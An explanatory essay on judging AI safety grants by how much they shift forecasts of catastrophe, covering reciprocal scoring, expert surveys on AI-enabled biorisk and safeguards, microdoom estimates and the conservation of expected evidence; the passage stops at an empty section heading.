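# Judging AI Safety Projects by How Much They Change Forecasts of Catastrophe

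## What is being proposed, and why?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. It includes technical research, work on laws and standards, public campaigns, and training for newcomers. Much of the concern is about an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, though people who estimate its probability define it differently. Charitable donors fund much of the work, and some researchers and funders have proposed that donors value a project by how much it changes forecasts of catastrophe. A *forecast shift* is the change in a stated probability that someone credits to a project. If well-informed forecasters put the risk at 10% without a project and 9% with it, the project has a forecast shift of one percentage point.

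### Why funders lack feedback

A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases, and its staff will probably notice if the nets work. Now suppose a research group lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 9.99%. Over 10,000 repetitions of the century, that would prevent one catastrophe on average. But people live through only one century, in which a catastrophe is about as likely with the project as without it. The outcome would also come too late to change the grants.

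The usual tools of charity evaluation don't solve this problem. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) lists ten ways of judging such work and marks randomised trials as impossible, because no one can try a different strategy in each of several worlds. A trial could test a more immediate outcome, such as whether lobbying gets a law passed, but most projects of this kind are too few and too different from one another. Fellowships are somewhat easier to evaluate, because an evaluator could compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. That would show something about their careers, but not how those careers affected the risk.

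Grantmakers are left mostly with judgement. NunoSempere writes that grant evaluators more often than not rely on expert intuition, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which focuses heavily on AI, tended to spend around an hour on each grant. (The piece was written a few years before it was published, so that figure may be out of date.) Manifund, a platform that gives individual "regrantors" a budget to hand on, says a good regrantor has taste, capacity and dealflow. As evidence that its programme works, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to Timaeus, then a new research organisation. Timaeus grew, merged with another group, and won a $160 million grant from the much larger funder Coefficient Giving. This is some evidence that the regrantors can spot a promising organisation, but it rests on two funders' opinions, and no one observed the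 risk itself at any stage.

The gap matters more as funding grows. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), which announces a new public database of projects seeking funding, predicts that billions of dollars will enter AI safety, partly from employees of AI companies whose shares have become valuable. It also reports that there are too few grantmakers to spend the money well, and that experienced grantmakers share their views only in private conversations. New donors therefore have no record of outcomes to consult and little access to the people whose judgement is used instead.

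### Forecasts, crowds and very small numbers

In this literature, a forecast is a probability someone assigns to a clearly worded event with a deadline. A *crowd forecast* combines many people's probabilities into one, on a public platform or in a panel of experts. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* names Metaculus and Good Judgment among the main platforms. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for ten cents, observers read the price as a 10% probability.

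*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by the forecasting researchers Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, comes closer than any other report to a design for the whole idea. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer polls of forecasters to markets for this purpose, mainly because polls tend to do better on questions that stay open for months or years. They also rely on *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records on questions that have since resolved. But a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't add to anyone's record for decades, and if extinction happens, it will never be scored.

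A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome assuming some other event happens, such as the chance of catastrophe if a certain law passes. A policymaker can use the difference between the forecasts with and without the law.

These differences are small, and the units need care. A fall from 10% to 8% is a fall of two *percentage points*, or 20% in relative terms. Advocates of the measure want the absolute figure, because halving a one-in-1,000 danger does far more good than halving a one-in-100,000 danger. A *basis point* is a hundredth of a percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) uses a smaller unit, the *microdoom*, which is one chance in a million, so 100 microdooms make a basis point.

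The 10% in these examples is only for illustration. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried experts put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A project that lowers the probability by one basis point would remove a two-thousandth of the risk by the worried group's estimate and a twelfth by the sceptics'.

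### Three readings of "forecast shift"

Valuing projects by forecasts can mean quite different procedures. An example that shows the difference is a project that truly lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one basis point, from the forecasters' estimate of 10% to 9.99%.

In a *with-and-without comparison*, forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe twice in advance, once assuming the project goes ahead and once assuming it does not. Karger and his co-authors propose this for policies and call the difference absolute risk mitigation. If a project would lower the risk from 10% to 9.99%, perfect judges would give those two numbers and credit it with one basis point. Outsiders don't need to have heard of the project, but the method works only if real judges can tell 9.99% from 10%.

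The wording of the two questions also matters. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, explains that a donor's gift is itself evidence that the project will do well, since the donor would not have backed a project that looked likely to fail. A forecaster who imagines "the world where this project got its money" will therefore imagine a good project and overrate the effect of the money. The forecaster has to ask what the grant would cause, and allow for the chance that other donors would fund the project if this one did not.

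FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, has tried a partial version. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes how, in late July 2026, the company collected 18 open funding proposals in AI safety and forecast the outcome of each with no donation, part of the requested amount, and the full amount. Forecasting all 54 scenarios cost $57. Full funding raised the estimated chance of success by 3 to 31 percentage points. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the tool estimated a 39% chance of reaching 250 listed parliamentary supporters outside the United States with no donation and a 70% chance with the full $1 million. It gave the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism a 78% chance of meeting its own target without a donation, and a $171,000 donation added only three points.

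Those are forecasts of uptake, meaning that a named outside body backs the work in a public record by the end of 2028. FutureSearch chose uptake because impact is hard to measure and reasonable people disagree about it. The forecasts therefore estimate which projects money would help reach a visible milestone, but not how much any milestone would lower the risk. None of the questions has resolved yet. As a check, the company ran a general-purpose AI agent on three of the proposals. For one, a technical project of the GPAI Policy Lab, the agent estimated a 28% chance of success without a donation, while FutureSearch's tool had estimated 11%. The tool estimated that the full $2.47 million would add 16 points. The agent and the tool could still agree about that gain, but the 17-point gap between their starting estimates gives some reason to doubt the tool's estimates.

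A *before-and-after movement* is simpler to observe. Someone compares a published forecast from before the project with one from afterwards and credits the project with the difference. In the example, the crowd's forecast starts at 10%, and the crowd learns of the project, understands it perfectly and moves to 9.99%. This is a favorable case, because forecasters also account for what they expect. If they had already thought the project 90% likely to succeed, their forecast would have been 9.991% beforehand (nine parts 9.99% to one part 10%), and the project's success would lower it by only a tenth of a basis point. The project would then get a tenth of the credit for the same effect on the risk. No funder appears to pay grantees by the movement of a public forecast of AI catastrophe.

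Under a *belief prize*, a funder names a judge, publishes the judge's probability, and pays whoever moves it. The philanthropic Future Fund ran such a contest on AI risk. In the example, the project earns nothing unless its results reach the judge, and a shift from 10% to 9.99% would hardly win a prize. An essay that convinced the judge that the risk had been 3% all along would move the judge's probability by 700 basis points without changing the risk. The prize may still be worth the money. A commenter on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* argued that if someone won the largest prize, the Future Fund might turn almost all its giving towards AI. The prize therefore pays for better decisions by the judge, which may or may not make the world safer.

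Karger and colleagues propose a stricter relative of the belief prize, in which teams win by writing explanations that make other forecasters more accurate. Suppose a reader first gives an event probability *p*, and then *p* + *Δ* after reading the explanation. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The explanation earns

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + *Δ* − *y*)²,

averaged over its readers. If it lifts a reader from 40% to 60% and the event happens, it earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. If the event does not happen, it loses the same amount. A persuasive but misleading explanation therefore costs its writers. The formula needs a *y*, however, so it works on questions that resolve soon and cannot score an argument about extinction by 2100.

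### The case for the measure

The best argument is that it would put very different kinds of work on one scale. At present, a donor choosing between a study of how neural networks work and a campaign in parliament has to compare citations with signatures. Under the proposal, a basis point of risk would count the same whichever project removed it. NunoSempere makes this argument for estimating risk reduction directly, while conceding that the result would be speculative and that evaluators might not trust their own figures. Measuring risk reduction also lets people with very different views of the future compare projects. One commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* observes that two people may disagree about whether the future holds 10²⁰ lives or 10⁴⁰ and still agree on which project averts more microdooms.

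The post is itself an example of how people estimate impact without forecasts. In its simplest model, the risk falls linearly by ten percentage points as the number of people working on AI safety grows from 350 to 10,000. That is 100,000 microdooms, or about ten for each of the 9,650 extra people. The arithmetic is sound, but the ten points are an assumption. Forecasts of the risk with and without the work, made by people with a track record, would at least replace that assumption with a judgement that others could question.

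Some donors already think in these terms. In 2022 Linch, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, proposed a "Basis Fund" for projects that could each cut existential risk by at least a basis point if all went well. Linch suggested paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, but called this a rough figure. In *.01% Fund* (2022), Linch complained that grant applications "never have numbers" for the risk they would remove, and hoped that a clear target would make applicants more ambitious. Other prices vary widely. NunoSempere reports a value of $20 billion per basis point from Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. NunoSempere's own figure for a bargain that funders should seize is about $5.4 million, calculated by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk by the amount of risk to be removed. Cotra's figure is some 3,700 times higher, but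 it concerns when reducing risk would be a better use of money than helping the world's poor, while NunoSempere's concerns how cheaply funders with a limited budget should buy risk reduction.

The number of basis points a project earns depends on what other risks humanity faces. A commenter on Linch's proposal gave the example of a project that completely removes a 1% risk. If there are no other dangers, total risk falls from 1% to zero, a gain of 100 basis points. If humanity also faces an independent 99% risk, total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of only one. Linch meant the fund mainly for fields with "more strategic clarity" than AI safety, where Linch thought it hard to say with confidence whether existing work raised or lowered the risk. By September 2022 Linch had no real plans to launch the fund.

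Another attraction is speed, since forecasters can answer a with-and-without question this week. Karger and his colleagues would also score the answers quickly, by having separate teams of skilled forecasters predict each other's answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring. Teams would get their scores "in days, not decades", but the scores would measure how well the teams had predicted one another. Karger and his colleagues warn that agreement between teams may reflect a shared mistake.

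The measure would also make funding decisions depend less on a grantmaker's taste. Karger and colleagues contrast it with the habit of deferring to the highest-paid person in the office. A donor can inspect a stated probability, and can ask several forecasters and see how much they disagree. The method can also be cheap. FutureSearch's exercise cost about three dollars a proposal, less than a few minutes of an expert's time. The low cost matters most for small grants that no expert will study for long. Someone still has to use their own taste to choose the forecasters and word the question, but those choices are easier to see than a hunch.

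Not every skilled forecaster thinks forecasting can be relied on for this. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), written by someone who was for about a year the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money market Manifold, estimates that effective altruists, a movement of donors who try to do the most good per dollar, have put close to $100 million into forecasting. It argues that this money has led to almost no demonstrably better decisions. One reader commented that they had used market odds on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference venue and how many emergency bags to keep there, which the author found interesting but not persuasive. Choosing between AI safety grants would be a far larger test of forecasting, since hundreds of millions of dollars are already involved.

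## How do forecasters estimate what a policy or project would achieve?

The 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues compares forecasts with and without a policy or project. This requires carefully worded questions and a way to pay forecasters when no outcome can settle a question. Researchers have tried parts of the procedure on COVID policies and on epidemics that AI might make more likely. For single careers and grants, people have mostly done their own calculations.

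### Asking about a policy that starts today

Under the proposal, forecasters imagine that a government adopts the policy immediately and that nothing else changes. Karger and his co-authors admit that this is impossible, but they ask for it because an ordinary conditional forecast mixes up the effect of a policy with the circumstances in which governments adopt it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of a face mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one. Forecasts about AI regulation would have the same problem. A strict law is probably more likely to pass after a frightening accident, so the worlds with the law might be more dangerous on average, even if the law helps. If forecasters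 are asked to suppose that the law starts today, they have no reason to imagine an accident that led to it.

Forecasters also need to know what "without the policy" means. The 2021 paper compares the risk under the policy with an ordinary forecast, which already includes some chance that a government adopts the policy later. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if a law never passes and 8% if it passes today. If forecasters think the law has a 40% chance of passing anyway, and would work just as well later, their ordinary forecast is 9.2%. Compared with that forecast, passing the law today lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points instead of 2. The 2022 proposal avoids this by comparing a world where the government adopts the policy with one where it doesn't.

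A charity rarely decides whether a law passes, so its own effect is smaller than the law's. If a campaign raises the law's chances from 40% to 50%, and the law would lower the risk by two percentage points, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average, or 20 basis points. This estimate needs one forecast of how much the campaign raises the law's chances and another of how much the law would lower the risk. FutureSearch's forecasts of uptake would supply only one of the two.

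Written as a formula, the 2022 proposal's absolute risk mitigation (ARM) for a disaster *X* and a policy *M* is

ARM(*M*) = *p*(*X* without *M*) − *p*(*X* with *M*).

A policy that helps has a positive ARM, and one that makes things worse has a negative one. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms in the opposite order, but the wording around it makes clear that this is the intended one.) To rank policies, a funder divides each ARM by the policy's cost. Policy *M* is a better buy than policy *N* if

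ARM(*M*) / Cost(*M*) > ARM(*N*) / Cost(*N*).

The policy that reduces risk most per dollar isn't always the best choice. Karger and his co-authors imagine three policies. One costs $1 million and lowers the risk by one point, another costs $100 million and lowers it by two, and the third costs $1 billion and lowers it by five. The $1 million policy removes 50 times as much risk per dollar as the $100 million policy. But a policymaker who has $100 million and can adopt only one of them should choose the $100 million policy, because it removes more risk in total. A donor choosing among many small projects can do well by ranking them per dollar, since any money left over can go to the next project on the list.

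The proposal also includes a check on whether forecasters' values are affecting their estimates. Organisers could describe a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system to forecasters first as an existing government programme, then as one of several new options. If forecasters give higher estimates of lives saved under the first description, they are probably favouring the status quo. The check seems useful for AI safety too, where a forecaster might favour an established research group over a new one with the same plan.

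Karger and colleagues use an imaginary expert, whose advice lowers a 10% risk of extinction to 8%, to illustrate how much their method might improve decisions. They assume that each part of the method, such as better explanations and trees of conditional questions, makes the advice more effective, by factors of 1.2, 1.25, 1.1 and 1.3. Together these factors increase the reduction from 2 to 4.3 percentage points, which would bring the risk down to 5.7%. They say the factors are guesswork, so the calculation illustrates the improvement they hope for and is not evidence that the method works.

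### Paying forecasters to predict each other

No one can check an ARM against what happened, and Karger and colleagues accept that such claims "can never be objectively resolved". Tournament organisers normally reward forecasters based on outcomes, but here they need a substitute.

They use reciprocal scoring instead. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two teams that don't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The median is the middle value, so a few extreme answers hardly change it. People earn more the closer their predictions are. When comparing policies, each team also makes and explains its own estimates. If the teams rank the policies in the same order, the organisers accept that ranking. If not, they can run another round in which the teams see each other's forecasts and reasons.

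Rewarding forecasters for giving matching answers may not make them try to find the truth. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do no work and write zero, do a quick search and write 100 million, or build serious models and write 500 million. Any of these would win, and once the others have settled on an answer, no one gains by changing their own. The 2021 paper proposes including someone who will do the work regardless. If the others know this, and expect everyone who works hard to reach the same answer, their best plan is to work hard too.

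That last expectation is the weak point for AI risk, because people who have studied the subject carefully disagree. The worried experts and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave very different estimates. A forecaster paid to match a team of those sceptics would do best to answer close to their estimate of 0.12%, whatever the forecaster believed. The organisers would largely determine the answer by choosing the teams.

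The paper also gives a mathematical version of the argument. Each forecaster has a private estimate *θ*ᵢ of the true value *θ* and submits an answer *f*. They lose α(*f* − *θ*)² for missing the truth, because they care about it a little, and π(*f* − *f̄*)² for missing the average answer *f̄* of the others, because the organisers pay for that. Their best answer is a weighted average of their best guess at the truth and their best guess at what the others will say:

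*f* = (α·E[*θ* | *θ*ᵢ] + π·E[*f̄* | *θ*ᵢ]) / (α + π).

If each person's private estimate is right on average, *θ*ᵢ is their best guess for both quantities, so they report what they believe. A larger prize also gives them a reason to do more research. But if everyone relies on the same mistaken study, their answers will still be close together, and they will still be paid.

Another problem is that a forecaster who has read an obscure article might ignore it, since the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and his co-authors recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A 10% chance seems optimistic for specialised AI safety research. If each person had a 1% chance, the whole team would miss it about 60% of the time, and a forecaster who knew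 about an important unpublished result would score better by ignoring it.

### How reciprocal scoring did in practice

Karger, Monrad and their co-authors compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring in June 2021. Their paper is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. They recruited participants from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed the attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten numbers for 30 June, such as the price of oil, the number of new COVID cases in India and the highest temperature in Sydney.

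The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to the actual numbers, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won the prizes. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the group paid for matching reality, −0.52 for the group paid for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. The 17 superforecasters did much better, at −0.87.

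The researchers also looked at the whole range of values that each person thought plausible. Here, the people paid for matching reality did somewhat better than those paid for matching the panel (−0.61 against −0.51), a statistically significant difference. Still, the study is good evidence that people try about as hard when the target is a panel of good forecasters as when it is the truth. But the questions were much easier than any about AI catastrophe, because they concerned familiar quantities less than a month ahead and the researchers gave participants a link to past data for each one.

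The COVID test was closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen highly accurate forecasters, spent two weeks estimating how many Americans COVID would kill that year. They gave one estimate with no sudden change in policy and one for each of 13 national policies, including a mask mandate, school closures and two bundles of measures. Forecasters earned a bonus for coming close to the other team's median, so their incentive was to predict other forecasters' estimates.

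The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). With the teams combined, the forecasters expected a mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths in 2020. They gave the highest figure, just over 40,000, to a bundle of the mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine came last, perhaps because forecasters thought no vaccine would arrive in time to save many lives that year.

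The two teams' agreement is encouraging, but they were not fully independent because they could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, even though they didn't talk to each other. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 people who answered said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They said the differences were small, about 15% on average.

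The forecasts without a policy change could be checked against official counts, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, and the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. An error like this might not change the ranking of policies. If a mask mandate prevents a fixed share of deaths, the forecast of 30,000 deaths prevented implies a share of about 11%, or about 41,000 deaths at the true toll, and the estimates for the other policies would rise in proportion. But anyone using the forecasts to decide whether a policy was worth its cost would have underestimated its benefit by about a quarter.

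No one could check the effects of the policies in the same way, so the researchers compared the forecasters' ranking with later statistical studies of similar measures. Forecasters had placed a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people and a contact-tracing programme near the bottom, and later studies also found weak effects for comparable measures. But forecasters thought the stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found little evidence for such orders. The researchers suggest that their imaginary order was stricter than most real American ones. If so, the later studies could neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

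### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

The clearest use of with-and-without forecasts for a danger from AI concerns the possibility that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might help someone without much training make a dangerous virus. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Such an epidemic would be far smaller than most definitions of an AI catastrophe require, and it need not involve AI.

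The median expert put the probability at 0.3%. The experts then considered abilities that AI systems might have by early 2026. If AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. Some other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the generalists' answers were much like the experts'.

The experts' median forecast fell most of the way back down when they assumed two sets of safeguards, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study. Under the first, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and defend against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic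 DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to produce live influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with both sets.

The absolute risk mitigation is 0.85 percentage points, or 85 basis points, for a single year. That would cancel about nine-tenths of the rise from 0.3%. Subtracting the 0.4% from the 1.5% that appears shortly before it in the study's abstract, which gives 1.1 points, is an easy mistake. The 1.5% belongs to the scenarios about AI's performance on tests and similar abilities.

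The 0.85-point reduction also applies only if the influenza scenario comes true. If a policymaker gives that scenario a 20% chance and the safeguards do nothing in other circumstances, adopting them now lowers the risk by only 0.17 points. They would probably do some good in other circumstances, so the real reduction would be larger, but we can't work out how much larger from the 0.85 figure alone. That figure also covers the whole package of safeguards, so it doesn't measure the effect of a campaign for one part of it.

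The rise to 1.5% also doesn't mean that passing the test would cause a fivefold increase in risk. If AI does as well as top virologists by early 2026, it has probably improved in many other ways, and forecasters will take those into account. This is the same problem as with the mask mandate, and the study had no equivalent of a policy that starts today to deal with it.

Most of the experts expected AI to pass the test after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top-performing team of virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5%. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3%. The two groups of respondents differed,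 and the later survey counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage as well as those that kill 100,000 people, which should if anything have raised the figure. This is weak evidence that what people say they would believe if something happened may differ from what they believe once it has.

The later survey also tested one step in the forecasters' reasoning. Active Site, a nonprofit, had run a trial in which 153 novices tried three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The trial randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, the median forecaster predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

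Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test of virology and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. After seeing the trial's results, 65 of them answered the survey again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still thought laboratory results mattered, and their median forecast would be 0.7% if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without.

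This is the closest any of these forecasts has come to being checked against events, and it checks only an intermediate step. The outbreak forecasts are for 2028, and a single year with or without an epidemic will reveal little about whether 0.3% was right. The 0.85-point estimate for the safeguards will be even harder to check, because it describes what two sets of measures would do in a scenario that may never occur. The COVID tournament paid for accuracy, but the Institute's summary doesn't mention any such payment.

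The trial is also evidence about who should make the estimates. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered specialists the most valid source of estimates, though a scarce one. But in Parry and colleagues' survey, the virologists were the least accurate group. They predicted success rates of 30% without language models and 40% with them, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking might differ in a larger survey.

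The workshop also discussed having language models imitate experts, which would be much cheaper. Participants disagreed about whether this is appropriate, and they considered calibration, meaning whether events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, an unsolved problem. Experts' forecasts aren't a firm standard for comparison either, because different groups of experts disagree. FutureSearch's three-dollar forecasts have the same problem. Agreement with experts would be reassuring, but the models and the experts could both be wrong about the risk.

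### Two scenarios for 24 risks

A much larger group, 272 experts, compared a world with more safety measures to one without them in a late 2025 survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's answers and reasons, and can change their minds. This has some of the benefits of reciprocal scoring, because experts have to consider what other informed people think, but it doesn't score them on how well they predict one another's answers.

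The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from false information to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, for the five years to late 2030. For each risk, they spread their probability over a scale of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), once for "business as usual", with no additional AI safety measures, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", where governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to deal with the risks. The average severity they forecast was lower with mitigations for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points.

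Those points measure average severity, not percentage points of risk, so they can't go into a formula for risk reduction. The average falls by 0.44 points if experts move 11% of their probability from catastrophic harm to negligible harm, and by the same amount if they move 44% from level 2 to level 1. The steps also differ enormously in size. Level 3 covers up to 99 casualties, while level 5 begins at a million deaths. So two mitigation packages with the same effect on average severity could prevent very different amounts of harm.

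The study's probabilities of catastrophic harm are more useful. The average fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between AI developers. For misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, the average fell by about eight percentage points to 9%. In the 2022 proposal's terms, each drop is an absolute risk mitigation of roughly 800 to 1,000 basis points, roughly ten times the 85 for the biorisk safeguards.

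The comparison is misleading, however, because more than $100 billion in financial losses is enough to count as "catastrophic" here, and a severe hurricane can cause that. Adding up the reductions also wouldn't give the total benefit of mitigation, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped terrorists make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a single catastrophe might involve several other risks on the list.

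The study's greatest limitation for valuing projects is that no one knows exactly what the experts were evaluating. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that a figure such as a share of national income would influence answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The reduction therefore can't be credited to a particular policy or compared with its cost. It is also unclear why the probabilities fell most for some of the most likely catastrophes. Experts may have thought those dangers easier to reduce, or the probabilities may have had more room to fall because they started higher.

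Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, without claiming that they match real frequencies. The forecasts run to 2030, so no one can yet compare even the business-as-usual figures with events. By then, the world will have adopted some mitigations and not others, so it probably won't match either scenario.

### Estimates for one career or one grant

Laws and industry-wide safeguards might change a risk by a percentage point. Most donors fund much smaller things, such as a researcher's salary. Nikola Jurkovic's 2023 post on microdooms estimates the effect of a single career. In its linear model, each extra person averts about ten microdooms.

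The post also includes a model with diminishing returns, in which each new person adds less than the one before. The risk reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people in the field and reaches 20 percentage points at 100,000 people. For a field of *n* people the reduction is

*R*(*n*) = 0.20 × ln(*n*) / ln(100,000).

The 351st person would then avert about 50 microdooms, five times as many as in the linear model. The result depends heavily on the field's starting size. If the field already had 1,000 people, the next person would avert about 17.

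Jurkovic's remaining model concerns the people already working in AI safety. It assumes that 350 of them have together lowered the risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average is 286 microdooms each, but the 35 most effective people would have averted about 2,600 each and the other 315 about 32 each. A donor would need to know which group a grantee belonged to, and the model doesn't provide a way to tell.

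The inputs to the other two models, like the linear model's ten points, are Jurkovic's own assumptions, and no one was paid to get them right. Even if forecasters supplied a better estimate of a larger field's total effect, someone would still have to decide how to divide that effect among thousands of people, and the three models divide it very differently.

NunoSempere did a similar exercise in 2022 for grants by Open Philanthropy, again multiplying one person's estimates. For GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI, the stated result was a reduction of 0.081%, but the inputs multiply to about 0.16 percentage points (16 basis points), which is twice as much. At NunoSempere's price of about $5.4 million per basis point, this mistake would change the value of the grant by more than $40 million. The untested inputs are probably a larger source of error. Readers can find and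 correct the multiplication mistake because NunoSempere wrote the inputs down.

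## When a forecast falls, has the risk fallen?

A forecast of catastrophe can fall because someone has made the world safer, or because people have learned that it was safer than they thought. Suppose a company improves the security around a dangerous AI model so that thieves can no longer copy it. Forecasters who learn of this should lower their estimates. They should also lower them if researchers test the model and find it less capable than feared. Judging the projects by the change in forecasts would give both credit, but only the security work made the world safer.

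A forecast can fall when the risk hasn't, as happens with medical scans. A clear scan lowers a doctor's estimate that a patient will die of cancer, but it doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour. A scan that finds a tumour raises the estimate, but it may save the patient's life by letting a surgeon operate. A hospital that paid its radiologists each time the estimate fell would pay them for scanning healthy patients and not for finding treatable tumours.

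Security upgrades and rules for screening DNA orders mostly affect the risk directly. Tests of AI models, laboratory trials and forecasts mostly supply information, which can reduce the risk only if it changes what somebody does.

### Why evidence has no expected direction

Probability theory limits how a project that only supplies information can change a forecast. If a forecaster is coherent, meaning their probabilities obey the laws of probability, then the average of the forecasts they might hold after seeing a study's result, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the forecast they hold now. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It is also called the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, according to an entry titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on the forum LessWrong.

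The proof is short. Let *H* be a catastrophe and *E* an alarming result. The result will either be alarming or not, so the probability of *H* is the probability of *H* with *E* plus the probability of *H* without *E*. That gives

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*),

where P(*H* | *E*) is the forecast after an alarming result. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay rearranged the equation to show the changes:

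0 = [P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H*)] × P(*E*) + [P(*H* | not *E*) − P(*H*)] × P(not *E*).

Before a study's result is known, the possible rise in the forecast multiplied by its probability equals the possible fall multiplied by its probability. A forecaster who is nearly sure that a study will be reassuring should therefore lower the forecast only slightly if it is, and raise it a lot if it isn't.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers took an improper life as proof of witchcraft, but they also took a good life as proof, because they said witches pretended to be virtuous. If both answers would make an accuser more suspicious, the accuser should have been more suspicious before asking. Likewise, someone who would worry less about AI whichever way a test came out should already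 worry less before the test.

Suppose a grant applicant promises that a study will lower the forecast of catastrophe by one percentage point, and the study will only supply information. A coherent forecaster who believed the promise would lower the forecast today, before seeing the results. The average change in the forecast across the study's possible results is zero, whether the study is excellent or worthless. An excellent study will move the forecast further than a worthless one, up or down, and a funder can pay for that instead by estimating the study's value of information.

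The rule applies to what forecasters expect of their own forecasts. A donor who knows more than the crowd can sometimes predict which way the crowd's forecast will move. For example, a donor who has seen unpublished test results showing that a model is harmless can expect the crowd's forecast to fall when the results are published. That fall measures how wrong the crowd was. Correcting the crowd may be worth paying for, but it doesn't make the model any safer.

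Real forecasters also break the rule, because they are not perfectly coherent. Some will shift their forecasts in a predictable direction after reading a vivid report, even if it contains nothing new. This is a further problem for anyone who wants to pay for changes in forecasts, since the predictable part of a change reflects the forecasters' mistakes.

### How a useful warning loses credit

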